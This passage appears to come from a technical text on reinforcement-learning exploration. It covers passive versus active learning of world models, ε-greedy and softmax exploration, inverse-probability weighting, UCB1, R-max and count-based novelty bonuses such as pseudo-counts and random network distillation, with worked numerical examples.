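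In one task, steering a point through a maze, only the active agent reached the goal. The places along its final path had appeared a median of 650 times in the training data. The median was 54.5 for the passive agent that had access to the whole record from the start, and 37 for the one that received the data in the original order. The passive agents had drifted into places with little data, where the world model made larger errors. Those errors led to worse actions, which took the agents further from the places the data covered well.

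Even when Chen and colleagues gave the passive agents the same world model as the active agent throughout training, the passive agents still did worse, to varying degrees. A policy can learn to exploit errors in the sequences a world model generates, and an agent that never acts doesn't find out that the rewards in those sequences aren't real.

Expert demonstrations alone were not enough for good performance, but adding data from agents that had explored widely helped. One agent matched the active agent's performance after collecting new steps of its own equal to only 6% of its offline dataset. It collected them when its world model was making large errors, which was when new data was most useful.

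### Can an agent learn how to experiment by watching?

Passive data can teach an agent how to find out what its actions do, even if the data don't show what those actions do. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network on records of an expert program. In each episode, five variables, A to E, influence one another in a new, random pattern. The expert sets each variable in turn and sees how the others respond. It then receives a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and uses what it has learned to choose the best action. The network learns only to imitate the expert and takes no actions during training.

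The training records left out every system in which D influenced E, directly or through other variables. The tests used systems in which D strongly influenced E. The network ran the experiments, discovered the influence, and came close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the best ones more often than those of simpler rules, such as picking the variable most strongly correlated with E.

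The records contained no example of D affecting E, so the network could not have learned that effect from them. It had learned a procedure for discovering effects. Lampinen and colleagues checked this by removing the experiments from both training and testing. In one version the network went straight to the goal, and in another it watched the variables change without being able to set them. The network that watched did better than the one that went straight to the goal, but both did much worse than the network that could intervene.

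The training data also had to include many different patterns of influence. The original records used 1,277. With 428, the network still handled new systems to some extent, but with 195 it did poorly.

Lampinen and colleagues found a similar ability in Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. The model had to work out whether colour, shape or texture earned a reward, by changing objects and seeing what happened. After four worked examples in which one of these features never earned the reward, the model could still identify that feature when it did, but only if the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning.

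These learners were passive, but their data recorded many interventions and their results. The expert had set variables independently of their hidden causes. The physician's record contains no such interventions, so a network that imitated it would learn to prescribe by habit. Lampinen and colleagues caution that their systems were small and allowed few possible experiments, and they expect active training to give more robust strategies.

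### World models trained on narrow data

Many developers now train world models on much larger collections of video, most of which have no record of the actions taken. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) describes *latent-action models*, which try to infer the missing actions from the change between one frame and the next. If a car slows down, for instance, the model may infer something that corresponds to braking. This supplies the missing labels, but it doesn't provide examples of manoeuvres the driver never made or show why the driver braked.

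Data from skilled people are narrow even when they include the actions. *PlayWorld* (2026) compares a robot world model trained on human demonstrations with one trained on the robot's own undirected play. The table gives the average squared error of the predicted images for each kind of event.

| Event | Trained on demonstrations | Trained on robot play | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 280 | 275 | 2% |
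| Missed grasp | 281 | 259 | 8% |
| Deformation | 429 | 367 | 14% |
| Collision | 354 | 297 | 16% |
| Slip | 325 | 259 | 20% |
| Slide | 341 | 263 | 23% |

The two models predict success almost equally well, and success is mostly what demonstrations show. The differences are larger for events that a skilled operator avoids. Human play was less useful than robot play, and the model trained on human play had a slightly higher error for slips than the one trained on demonstrations.

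Such errors can lead to dangerous choices on the road. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* also tested decisions made using Vista, a driving model that seldom predicted a collision half a second before a real one. In six trials, a van drove towards a pedestrian dummy on a cart. At several moments in each trial, a world model generated one video of the van driving on and another of it braking, and a scoring rule picked the better outcome. The choice counted as correct if it matched what the human safety driver had done.

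Before the dummy began to cross, Vista's videos led to the correct choice every time. Once the dummy was in the van's path, they led to braking in 9 of 30 decisions. In one of these videos, the dummy stayed the same distance away as the van drove on. The team's own model, which had also learned from accident videos, led to braking in all 30, but it also led to braking too early in 3 of the 30 decisions before the crossing. Six trials with one van are a small sample, but Vista's failures to brake are consistent with its results on accident footage.

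Asking what would have happened in a particular recorded drive if the car had acted differently raises a further difficulty. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model is usually given the alternative action and the scene up to the moment of decision, but not the rest of the log. If a cyclist then turned left, the model has to guess this even though the log contains it. In simulated drives where the true outcome of the alternative action was available, the predictions of two driving models did not match it. Data covering a wider range of actions would not be enough to answer the question, because it concerns what would have happened on one occasion rather than what an action does in general.

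Wider coverage is hard to get on real roads. As *SAFER* (2026) notes, driving logs contain few failures, and a model that learns from its own driving has to cause them. SAFER instead learns from other drivers' offline mistakes, with an expert marking what they should have done. *OnlineWM* (2026) looks for cases in which a world model responds wrongly to an action and uses a simulator to train the model on them. The model then followed actions more accurately, including in rare combinations of action and scene.

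*ReSim* used a simpler method, adding 88,000 clips from a simulator to about four million clips of real driving. The simulated clips made up about 2% of the total. Some of the simulated cars followed a competent driving program, while others picked their steering and speed at random.

The developers then tested whether the model could choose between two driving programs in 300 scenes where one succeeded and the other failed. On a driving score out of 100, each program alone got about 47, and a perfect chooser would have got 94. Choosing with Vista's predictions gave 59, less than the 67 from averaging the two planned routes. ReSim scored 70 when trained without the simulated clips and 74 when trained with them, so the clips added about four points, and the rest of its advantage over Vista came from other changes to the model and its training.

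## What does random action add, and what does it cost?

The simplest way to give an agent a contrast is to have it act at random now and then. An *ε-greedy* agent does this with a small probability ε (epsilon). At every step it does the following:

1. Compare the current estimates Q(s,a) for all the actions available in state s.
2. With probability 1 − ε, take the action with the highest estimate.
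3. With probability ε, draw an action at random from the whole list, each equally likely, and take that.
4. Observe the reward and the next state, and update the estimate for the action taken.

If there are A actions, each non-greedy action has probability ε/A. The random draw can also select the greedy action, which has the remaining probability.

*Softmax* choice, also known as Boltzmann exploration, gives better-looking actions a higher probability:

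π(a|s) = e<sup>Q(s,a)/τ</sup> / Σ<sub>b</sub> e<sup>Q(s,b)/τ</sup>.

τ is the *temperature*. As *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) explains, the agent is greedy at τ = 0 and chooses evenly among the actions when τ is very large. If two actions have estimates of 1 and 0.5, the agent picks the second with probability 27% at τ = 0.5 and 0.7% at τ = 0.1. Language models use the same formula to sample their next word.

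If the action is a number, such as a dose or a steering angle, the agent usually adds noise to the greedy action, often drawn from a normal distribution. The probe in the reactor example was this kind of noise. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) describes ε-greedy as a form of persistent excitation, the condition that engineers require such probes to meet.

### A randomised experiment with known probabilities

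Suppose an agent has four actions and ε = 0.1, and visits one state 1,000 times with the same action on top throughout. Each of the other three actions has a probability of 0.1/4 = 0.025, so the agent tries it about 25 times, against 925 times for the greedy action. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference between a rare action and the greedy one is

√(1/25 + 1/925) ≈ 0.20.

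The agent will usually detect an effect of 0.6 but can easily miss one of 0.2. Almost all of the error comes from the 25 trials, and halving it takes 4,000 visits. Choosing evenly among the four actions would cut the error to 0.09 in the original 1,000 visits, but the agent would then take the action with the highest estimated value only a quarter of the time.

As with the commuter's coin, the comparison estimates the action's effect, and it can also show whether the agent's actions matter at all. For example, a robot arm can move an object only when the object is within reach. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if the object's next position depends on the action under one policy that gives every action a chance, it depends on the action under every such policy. The agent can therefore use any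 of these policies to find out whether its actions matter, although some need more data than others.

Pooling data from different states takes more care. Suppose the commuter now hears the traffic report and follows an ε-greedy rule with ε = 0.2. The highway is better in clear traffic and the back road in heavy traffic, so she takes the highway on 90% of clear mornings and 10% of heavy ones, just as her neighbour did. Her plain averages would mislead her in the same way as his log. But she knows the probability of each choice she made, so she can correct for it with *inverse-probability weighting*:

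estimated value of a = (1/n) × Σ<sub>i</sub> 1{a<sub>i</sub> = a} × r<sub>i</sub>/p<sub>i</sub>.

The indicator 1{…} is 1 on mornings when she took road a and 0 otherwise, r<sub>i</sub> is the reward, and p<sub>i</sub> is the probability that her rule gave to that road that morning. A choice with probability 0.1 is made about one time in ten and is counted ten times, so on average each kind of morning counts in proportion to how often it occurs. *Taming the Monster* (2014) uses the same formula to estimate the reward of a whole policy, counting only the cases in which that policy would have made the recorded choice.

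Over 1,000 mornings, half of them clear, she can expect to arrive on time by the highway 405 times in clear traffic and 10 times in heavy traffic. The figures for the back road are 40 and 270. The estimates are then

highway: (405/0.9 + 10/0.1)/1,000 = 0.55
back road: (40/0.1 + 270/0.9)/1,000 = 0.70.

These are the true rates for a driver who picks a road regardless of traffic. She doesn't need to record the traffic if she records the probabilities. Her neighbour's log can't be corrected this way because it contains neither the traffic nor the probabilities.

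*Effective Evaluation using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (2017) suggests meeting the positivity condition by keeping all probabilities above a minimum, which ε-greedy does automatically. But small probabilities make the estimates erratic. In the example with four actions, each trial of a rare action counts 40 times. If such an action always gives a reward of 2 and the agent tries it 30 times instead of the expected 25, the estimate is 2.4. Within a single state, where the probabilities stay the same, a plain average of the action's rewards is more accurate.

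The problem gets much worse with many actions. A shop that shows one of 10,000 products with ε = 0.1 gives each non-greedy product a probability of 0.00001, so one click on it counts as 100,000 clicks. *Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems* (2022) concludes that the method isn't viable for recommender systems in production. One remedy is to randomise over fewer actions. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) compares spreading choices evenly over 10,000 actions with spreading them over the ten that look best on noisy estimates. Randomising over only ten gave much tighter estimates for a policy that uses the ten truly best actions, but it gives no data on the others.

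### The price of a constant ε, and how to lower it

In the greedy agent's example, arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and arm B with probability 0.5. An agent with ε = 0.1 will eventually rank them correctly, but it will still pull B in 5% of rounds, losing an average of 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 per round. Over 10,000 rounds it loses about 100, compared with at least 300 on average for the greedy agent. Its regret still grows in proportion to time, because it keeps exploring at the same rate after it has learned which arm is better.

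The obvious fix is to lower ε as the estimates improve. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, prove that regret grows only like log n if the exploration probability in round n is

ε<sub>n</sub> = min(1, cK/(d²n)),

where K is the number of arms. The rewards must lie between 0 and 1, c must be large enough (above 5 will do), and d must be positive and no larger than the gap between the best arm and the next best.

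The proof balances two ways of picking a worse arm, either at random or because the averages rank the arms wrongly. In round n, the agent picks any given arm at random with probability c/(d²n), which adds up to about (c/d²) × log n pulls of that arm over the first n rounds. With that many pulls, the chance of a wrong ranking falls faster than 1/n, so mistakes made while exploiting add only a limited amount to the total.

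For the two arms, with d = 0.2 and c = 5, the agent acts entirely at random for the first 250 rounds. After that, ε falls as 250/n. The table shows the expected loss from random pulls alone.

| Rounds | Constant ε = 0.1 | Decaying ε |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 117 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 232 |

The decaying schedule loses slightly more reward over the shorter period and far less over the longer one. A faster decay, such as ε<sub>n</sub> = 1/n², can leave the agent stuck like a greedy one, because it makes fewer than two random choices on average, however long it runs.

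The agent has to know d, but the gap is one of the things it is trying to learn. Auer and colleagues ran their method on seven bandits for 100,000 rounds each. With the true gap and the best c for each bandit, the method nearly always beat the alternatives. But no single c worked reasonably well on all seven, and performance usually fell quickly when c moved away from its best value. The method also did worse when a bandit had several inferior arms of very different quality, because a random draw picks a terrible arm as often as a nearly good one.

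An agent that doesn't know the gap can choose ε based on the length of the task. Over T rounds, random pulls lose about εT in reward. They leave an error of about 1/√(εT) in the estimates, which can lose the agent up to another T/√(εT). The two losses are equal at ε = T<sup>−1/3</sup>, where each is about T<sup>2/3</sup>. Over a million rounds, that means ε = 0.01 and a loss on the order of 10,000. *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation* (Singh, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this rate with √T, or 1,000 here, for methods that favour actions with uncertain estimates.

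These results assume that the arms' reward distributions never change. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) shows that when the best arm changes once, worst-case regret is at least T/8 for every constant ε. An arm with a long record of high rewards keeps a high average well after another arm has overtaken it. A larger ε shortens the agent's delay in switching but loses more reward to random pulls before the change.

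Commercial systems face additional constraints. In *Optimization of Epsilon-Greedy Exploration*, Che and McInerney (2025) study recommender systems that show random items to a fraction of users to learn who likes a newly released title. The system may update only once a day, traffic varies, and interest in a title can fade within a week or two. Che and McInerney's method calculates how each day's exploration would improve later recommendations, chooses the exploration rates with the lowest expected regret, and recalculates after every batch of data. In tests on recommendation datasets, it matched or beat the best rule of thumb in each setting. In these short tasks, it could also beat a version of Thompson sampling that updates in batches.

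### Why softmax can stop too early

Softmax rarely chooses actions that look terrible. But it treats an average from one trial the same as an average from a thousand, so it can abandon an action after one unlucky result.

*Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2017) shows that steadily lowering the temperature τ doesn't solve this. If the average rewards of two arms differ by Δ, 1/τ has to grow at least as fast as (log t)/Δ, where t is the number of rounds so far. Otherwise the agent pulls the worse arm too often, even when it knows both averages exactly. But if 1/τ is above 2 log t in every round, regret grows in proportion to time on some bandits.

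Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, while arm B now always gives 0.5. The gap is 0.2, so 1/τ should grow like 5 log t. With probability 0.3, A gives 0 on its first pull. The chance of choosing A in round t is then below t<sup>−2.5</sup>, and these chances sum to less than 17% over all rounds from the third onwards. Overall, the agent has about a one in four chance of never pulling the better arm again. An ε-greedy agent whose ε falls like 1/n would return to A however low its average reward was.

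Softmax is equivalent to adding random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each arm's scaled estimate and picking the arm with the highest total. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' remedy is to make this noise proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has tried the arm, so an arm tried once gets ten times as much noise as one tried 100 times. Worst-case regret over T rounds with K arms is then at most of the order of √(KT) × log K, and the agent doesn't need to know the gap.

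### When one random step isn't enough

In a bandit, a single random choice is enough to try an action and see its reward. But in longer tasks, an action may lead to a reward only if the right actions follow it. Suppose a reward comes only after 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options. An agent that always acts at random succeeds with probability 1/2²⁰, or about once in a million attempts.

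An ε-greedy agent can do far worse. If there are two actions, ε = 0.1 and the greedy choice is wrong at every step, the agent makes the right choice with probability 0.05 each time. It makes five right choices in a row with probability 0.05⁵, or about once in 3.2 million attempts. *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto, 2020) gives the probability of a particular sequence of k exploratory actions as (ε/A)<sup>k</sup>, where A is the number of available actions.

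Guarantees that assume unlimited time don't reveal this problem. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) proves that if ε never falls below some positive minimum, every sequence of events the agent could produce within an episode occurs infinitely often. Its learning program relies on this to recover a causal rule exactly. But in the 20-step task where the greedy choice is always wrong, the agent would need about 10²⁶ attempts on average to produce the right sequence.

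The agent succeeds much more often if its greedy choice is already right for the first 19 steps and wrong only at the last. The probability is then 0.95¹⁹ × 0.05, or about one success in 53 attempts. Random steps work well for finding small improvements to a policy, but poorly for finding a different policy whose early steps bring no reward.

### Repeating a random action

Dabney and colleagues propose εz-greedy, a method that makes exploratory actions last longer. It follows the greedy policy with probability 1 − ε. Otherwise it draws a random action and a random number n, and takes that action for n steps. The probability of n is proportional to 1/n², so 61% of the random actions last only one step, but 3% last 20 or more.

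If the 20 correct choices are all the same action, such as "move right", an agent with ε = 0.1 now has at least a 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.031 chance of making them all, or about one in 640. Most repeats are short, so the method stays close to ordinary ε-greedy, but the occasional long ones take the agent to distant states. Some animals search for food in a similar pattern.

Dabney and colleagues tested the method on 57 Atari games with an agent called R2D2. The median score rose from 16.4 to 17.8, where 1 matches a human player, and the agent's average shortfall on games where it trailed humans fell from 0.102 to 0.077. A more complex method that rewards the agent for unfamiliar screens helped on some of the hardest games but lowered the median to 11.1.

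Repetition helps only if the same action keeps taking the agent somewhere useful. Dabney and colleagues expect it to do worse than ordinary ε-greedy if an action's effect differs from state to state, or if many obstacles end the episode. An agent can also waste thousands of steps walking into a wall, and repeating a random action for a long time may be dangerous where mistakes do lasting harm. *State-Novelty Guided Action Persistence in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that drawing the number of repeats from a fixed distribution was ineffective in complex tasks, especially those involving physical contact, and that choosing it based on the state's novelty worked better.

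### When is ε-greedy enough?

Despite these problems, many successful agents explore with nothing more than ε-greedy. Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, explain this with a quantity they call the *myopic exploration gap*. For a greedy policy π, when the states and actions can be listed in a table, it is

α = the largest value of (V<sup>π′</sup> − V<sup>π</sup>)/√c over all policies π′ and numbers c ≥ 1,

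where V is the expected total reward in an episode. The number c has to be large enough that neither π′ nor π reaches any state-action pair more than c times as often as the exploring agent does. It resembles the concentrability coefficient for offline data, except that the agent now collects the data itself. A large α means that some better policy lies close enough for random steps to reveal it, and that policy doesn't have to be the best one.

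Dann and colleagues prove that the number of episodes in which the agent's greedy policy is still poor is at most about

H² × D/α²,

where H is the number of steps in an episode, D measures how complicated the problem is, and α is the smallest gap among the poor policies. Logarithmic factors come on top. The agent must refit its value estimates to all its data before each episode, and its family of value functions must contain the correct one and stay accurate enough under those updates. They also prove a lower bound showing that the dependence on 1/α² is unavoidable.

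Their example is a grid in which the agent needs 13 correct moves to reach a goal. If the only reward is at the goal, α can be as small as ½(ε/A)<sup>13/2</sup>. With four possible moves (A = 4) and ε = 0.1, 1/α² can then reach about 3 × 10²¹. If small rewards also lie along the path, B steps apart, the agent needs only B correct moves to find an improvement, and α is at least (1/26) × (ε/A)<sup>B/2</sup>. For B = 2, 1/α² is at most about a million. But if the small rewards lead into a far corner, the agent learns to collect them, and α is then as small as in the grid without them.

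By the same analysis, if finding an improvement takes at most h unlikely actions, regret over T episodes grows no faster than about T<sup>(h+1)/(h+2)</sup> with a suitable ε. In a contextual bandit h is 1, which gives the T<sup>2/3</sup> rate again. For h = 13 the exponent is 14/15, so the bound grows almost in proportion to T.

Singh and colleagues studied *Q-learning*, the kind of update that the Atari networks used. For a smoothed version of ε-greedy with decaying ε, they proved that regret over N steps grows no faster than about N<sup>9/10</sup>. This was the first such guarantee for Q-learning without an added incentive to try uncertain actions. The guarantee applies when the agent would keep returning to every state under any policy it might follow. It is not known whether the rate can be improved to N<sup>2/3</sup>. For softmax, their bound becomes nearly linear in N when the best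 actions are only slightly better than the others.

Bounds of this kind may be uninformative about real tasks. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, call those of Dann and colleagues "impractical and often vacuous". To find what separates easy environments from hard ones, Laidlaw and colleagues mapped every state of 155 common test environments, including Atari games and mazes. In 104 of them, an agent would act optimally by choosing the action with the highest value *under random play*, which is the expected total reward if every later action were random. PPO, a widely used algorithm that explores at random, found the best policy within five million steps in 80 of these 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51.

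The reason is that random play can show which move is better, even when it performs badly. After a step towards a goal, random moves are more likely to reach it. But the agent needs enough tries to detect the difference. In the task with 20 choices, random play earns a reward about once in 500,000 tries after the right first move, and never after the wrong one. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore define an *effective horizon*, which combines how many steps ahead the agent must search with how many random continuations it needs to judge each option. The amount of data required grows exponentially with this number instead of with the full length of the task, and bounds based on it predicted the performance of PPO better than earlier bounds did. Those environments involved no chance events, but *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends the approach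 to more than 150 environments that do.

Training on several tasks can also help an agent find distant rewards. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Sample Efficient Myopic Exploration Through Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Tasks*, consider a long hallway with a separate task for reaching each position. An agent that has learned to reach the nineteenth position can use that policy, with some random steps, to look for the twentieth. If the exploration probability at step h is 1/(h + 1), each attempt succeeds with probability at least 1/420. The number of rounds needed to master all the tasks grows only polynomially with the length of the hallway, whereas it would grow exponentially if the agent trained on the last task alone. This depends on someone providing tasks close enough together that each solution leads most of the way to the next.

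## How do visit counts steer an agent to what it has tried least?

An ε-greedy agent chooses evenly among all actions when it explores, so it is as likely to pick one it has tried a thousand times as one it has tried twice. An agent that counts its tries can direct its exploration better, because its estimate of an action's value may be further off when it has tried that action less. To each estimate, it adds an *exploration bonus* that shrinks as the action's count grows, and it picks the action with the highest total.

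### The upper confidence bound

A *concentration inequality* limits how likely an average is to stray far from the true mean. Suppose an agent has pulled an arm n times, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and their true mean is μ. For any margin c, the Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality gives

P(average ≤ μ − c) ≤ e<sup>−2nc²</sup>.

Auer and colleagues choose c so that the right-hand side equals t<sup>−4</sup>, where t is the number of rounds so far. That requires 2nc² = 4 ln t, so

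c = √(2 ln t / n).

The average plus c is the arm's *upper confidence bound*. Their algorithm, UCB1, pulls each arm once and then always pulls the arm with the highest bound. The table shows two arms after 1,000 rounds, when 2 ln t is about 13.8.

| Pulls | Average reward | Bonus | Upper confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.93 |

UCB1 pulls the arm with the lower average because an average from 50 pulls is much less certain than one from 950. If that arm's average stays at 0.40, the agent goes back to the other arm after about 85 more pulls.

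At t = 1,000, t<sup>−4</sup> is one in a trillion, which leaves room for a correction. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that the inequality doesn't apply directly, because the number of pulls depends on the results, and an agent tends to stop pulling an arm just after bad luck. Allowing for every possible count from 1 to t raises the bound on the probability of an error to t<sup>−3</sup>. *Logarithmic regret bounds for Bandits with Knapsacks* (2015) gives twice that figure for errors in either direction.

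Researchers call this *optimism in the face of uncertainty*. As *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) explains, an arm can have a high bound because its average is high or because the agent has rarely pulled it, and both are good reasons to pull it. An optimistic agent overrates nearly every arm but corrects those errors by pulling the arms, whereas a greedy agent never corrects its estimate of an arm it underrates.

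UCB1 doesn't choose arms at random, yet Bareinboim and colleagues describe each pull as an intervention, do(x). The agent sets the arm using only its own record. For its averages to be reliable, however, that record must not predict the hidden causes of the next reward. If heavy traffic came in spells of several days, a late arrival yesterday would affect the commuter's choice today and predict today's traffic, so her averages could mislead her. She couldn't correct them with inverse-probability weighting, because UCB1 gives every choice a probability of 0 or 1.

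### What the bonus costs in a bandit

Auer and colleagues prove that UCB1's expected regret after T rounds is at most

8 × Σ<sub>i</sub> (ln T)/Δ<sub>i</sub> + (1 + π²/3) × Σ<sub>i</sub> Δ<sub>i</sub>,

where the sums run over the worse arms and Δ<sub>i</sub> is how far arm i's mean falls short of the best. For the earlier arms A and B, with success rates of 0.7 and 0.5, the limit is 369 after 10,000 rounds and 553 after a million. The greedy agent loses at least 300 and 30,000 on average. Unlike the decaying ε, UCB1 needs no advance knowledge of the gap.

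In the proof, once the agent has pulled a worse arm 8 ln T/Δ² times, that arm's bonus is at most Δ/2. Unless a confidence bound has failed, the arm's average is also at most Δ/2 above its true mean, so the average plus the bonus cannot exceed the best arm's true mean. The best arm's bound lies above that mean, so the agent pulls the best arm instead. The bounds fail so rarely that failures add only a constant to the expected number of times the agent pulls the worse arm.

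For arm B, this argument allows 1,842 pulls in 10,000 rounds. Lai and Robbins proved a lower bound in 1985 that comes to about 106 pulls, although it holds exactly only in the long run. Auer and colleagues also tested a version that accounts for how much each arm's rewards vary. It did about as well as a carefully tuned ε-greedy agent in most of their tests, though they could not prove a regret bound for it. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), UCB's worst-case regret with A arms over T rounds is on the order of √(AT), which no method can improve on by more than logarithmic factors.

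### Carrying a bonus back to earlier states

In longer tasks, the agent may have to travel to a state where it has something to learn. The R-max algorithm (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) gets it there by planning with an optimistic model. The agent counts how often it has taken each action in each state. Until a count reaches a fixed number m, the model assigns that action the highest possible reward in that state. After that, the model uses the average reward and next-state frequencies the agent has observed. The agent always follows the best policy under its current model.

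If that policy stays among familiar state-action pairs, the model predicts its reward accurately, and no other policy can be much better because the model overestimates the value of unfamiliar pairs. If the policy leads to an unfamiliar pair, the agent learns about it. According to *MDPs with Unawareness* (2014), R-max works because the agent either earns nearly the best possible reward or is likely to learn something new, and the number of pairs to learn about is limited.

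Suppose a wrong choice ends the attempt in the earlier task, where a reward comes only after 20 correct choices in a row. If the agent knows that chance plays no part, it needs to try each action only once (m = 1). It never repeats a wrong choice, because its model now records that the choice ends the attempt. There are only 20 wrong choices, so the agent gets the reward by its 21st attempt at the latest, whereas acting at random would take about a million attempts.

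Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, introduced a more gradual version, in which the bonus shrinks with every try. The agent computes its values from the equation

Q(s,a) = R̂(s,a) + γ × Σ<sub>s′</sub> P̂(s′|s,a) × max<sub>a′</sub> Q(s′,a′) + β/√n(s,a).

Here R̂ is the average observed reward, P̂ is the observed frequency of each next state, n(s,a) is how many times the agent has taken action a in state s, and β sets the size of the bonus. Each value includes the best value in the next state, so a bonus at the end of a route also raises the values of the actions that lead there.

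Suppose a route has three junctions, a wrong turn at any of them ends the trip, and the agent has found no reward yet. It has taken every turn 100 times except the correct turn at the last junction, which it has taken once. With β = 1, the familiar turns have a bonus of 0.1 and the unfamiliar one has a bonus of 1. With γ = 0.9, the correct turn at the first junction is worth

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.0,

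while the wrong turn is worth 0.1. The agent therefore heads for the unfamiliar turn from the start. If it looked only at the bonuses at the first junction, it would see 0.1 for both turns and might as well toss a coin.

The square root matters because the error of an average also shrinks like 1/√n. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Kolter and Ng that an agent with a bonus of at most β/n explores too little to guarantee near-optimal behaviour. After 100 tries, a bonus of β/n has fallen to 0.01β, compared with 0.1β for β/√n. Recent bonuses still rely on counts, and the one in *Learning Upper Lower Value Envelopes to Shape Online RL* (2025) also accounts for how much the value of the next state varies.

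### How many mistakes does the guarantee allow?

Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, count a step as a mistake if the agent's policy, from its current state, has an expected value more than ε below the best possible. (This ε is a margin of error, not a probability of acting at random.) With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of mistakes R-max makes is at most of the order of

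S²A / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶),

ignoring logarithmic factors, some of which involve δ. The theorem assumes a Markov decision process with S states and A actions, both finite, rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor γ below 1, and an agent that always knows which state it is in.

For 20 states, two actions, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, the formula gives a bound of about 5 × 10¹³ mistakes. The agent in the 20-choice task needed at most 420 steps, so the number is of little practical use. The formula is more useful for showing growth, since doubling the number of states quadruples the bound, whereas each extra choice in the chain doubles the time a random agent needs.

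Strehl and colleagues also prove that on some problems every algorithm makes at least on the order of (SA/ε²) × ln(S/δ) mistakes, which leaves a wide gap between the upper and lower bounds. *Directed Exploration in PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists a variant of R-max whose bound grows with S instead of S². *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2012) proves upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors, but the upper bound holds only when each action has at most two possible next states.

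Strehl and Littman point out that guarantees of this kind do not limit when the mistakes happen, since an agent may take a long time to reach some part of its environment. The guarantees also compare the agent only with the best policy from its current state, so an early choice that permanently cuts it off from a better region may count as just one mistake.

*Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (2016) reports that, in practice, algorithms with these guarantees often explore too much and earn little reward for a long time. Researchers who tested them typically adjusted the settings until the guarantee no longer applied.

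### Counting when no state recurs

An Atari agent may never see the same screen twice, and a robot's joint angles almost never repeat exactly, so nearly every visit count is zero or one. *Information-Based Exploration via Random Features for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that in continuous spaces the probability of returning to a state can be zero, which makes direct counts meaningless.

One solution, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), is to convert each state into a short code and count the codes. Bellemare and colleagues instead derive a *pseudo-count* from a density model, a program that learns how probable each screen is from the screens it has seen. Let ρ be the probability the model gives to a screen, and ρ′ the probability it gives to the same screen after seeing it once more. If the model were simply counting, there would be a count N and a total n such that

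ρ = N/n and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1).

Solving these equations for N gives

N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

As a check, suppose the screen has appeared in 10 of 100 observations. Then ρ = 10/100 and ρ′ = 11/101. The numerator is 0.1 × 90/101 = 9/101 and the denominator is 0.9/101, so the pseudo-count is 10, which matches the actual count.

The formula is useful when the model generalises. Suppose the agent reaches a new screen that resembles familiar ones. The model gives the screen a probability of 0.010, which rises to 0.012 after one viewing. The pseudo-count is 0.010 × 0.988/0.002, or about 5. The agent therefore treats the screen as if it had seen it about five times, and gives it a smaller bonus than a screen unlike any it has seen.

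Bellemare and colleagues tested the method on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time and then grew roughly in proportion to the real number of crossings. But it was much smaller than the real count, and the ratio between the pseudo-counts for the far side and the starting point was wrong. The method also depends on the density model, which must never give a screen a lower probability after seeing it. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) adds that the model must learn more slowly over time.

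### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, measure novelty without a density model. A neural network with fixed random weights turns each screen into a list of arbitrary numbers. A second network, the predictor, learns to produce the same numbers from the screens the agent visits. The bonus for a screen is the predictor's squared error, which is small on screens like those it has trained on and usually large on unfamiliar ones.

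A perfect predictor would match the random network everywhere, so the bonus would disappear even for new screens. Burda and colleagues tested for this problem with images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on zeros mixed with varying numbers of examples of another digit, then measured its error on new images of that digit. The error fell as the number of training examples rose, much as a count-based bonus would.

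The random network always produces the same output for the same screen, so chance events in the game don't make that output unpredictable, as they can when the bonus is for failing to predict what happens next. But the bonus only loosely matches real visit counts. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) finds that bonuses can be inconsistent even when visits are evenly spread, and reduces this inconsistency by using several random networks. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) addresses the same problem by drawing the target numbers from a normal distribution.

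### Montezuma's Revenge

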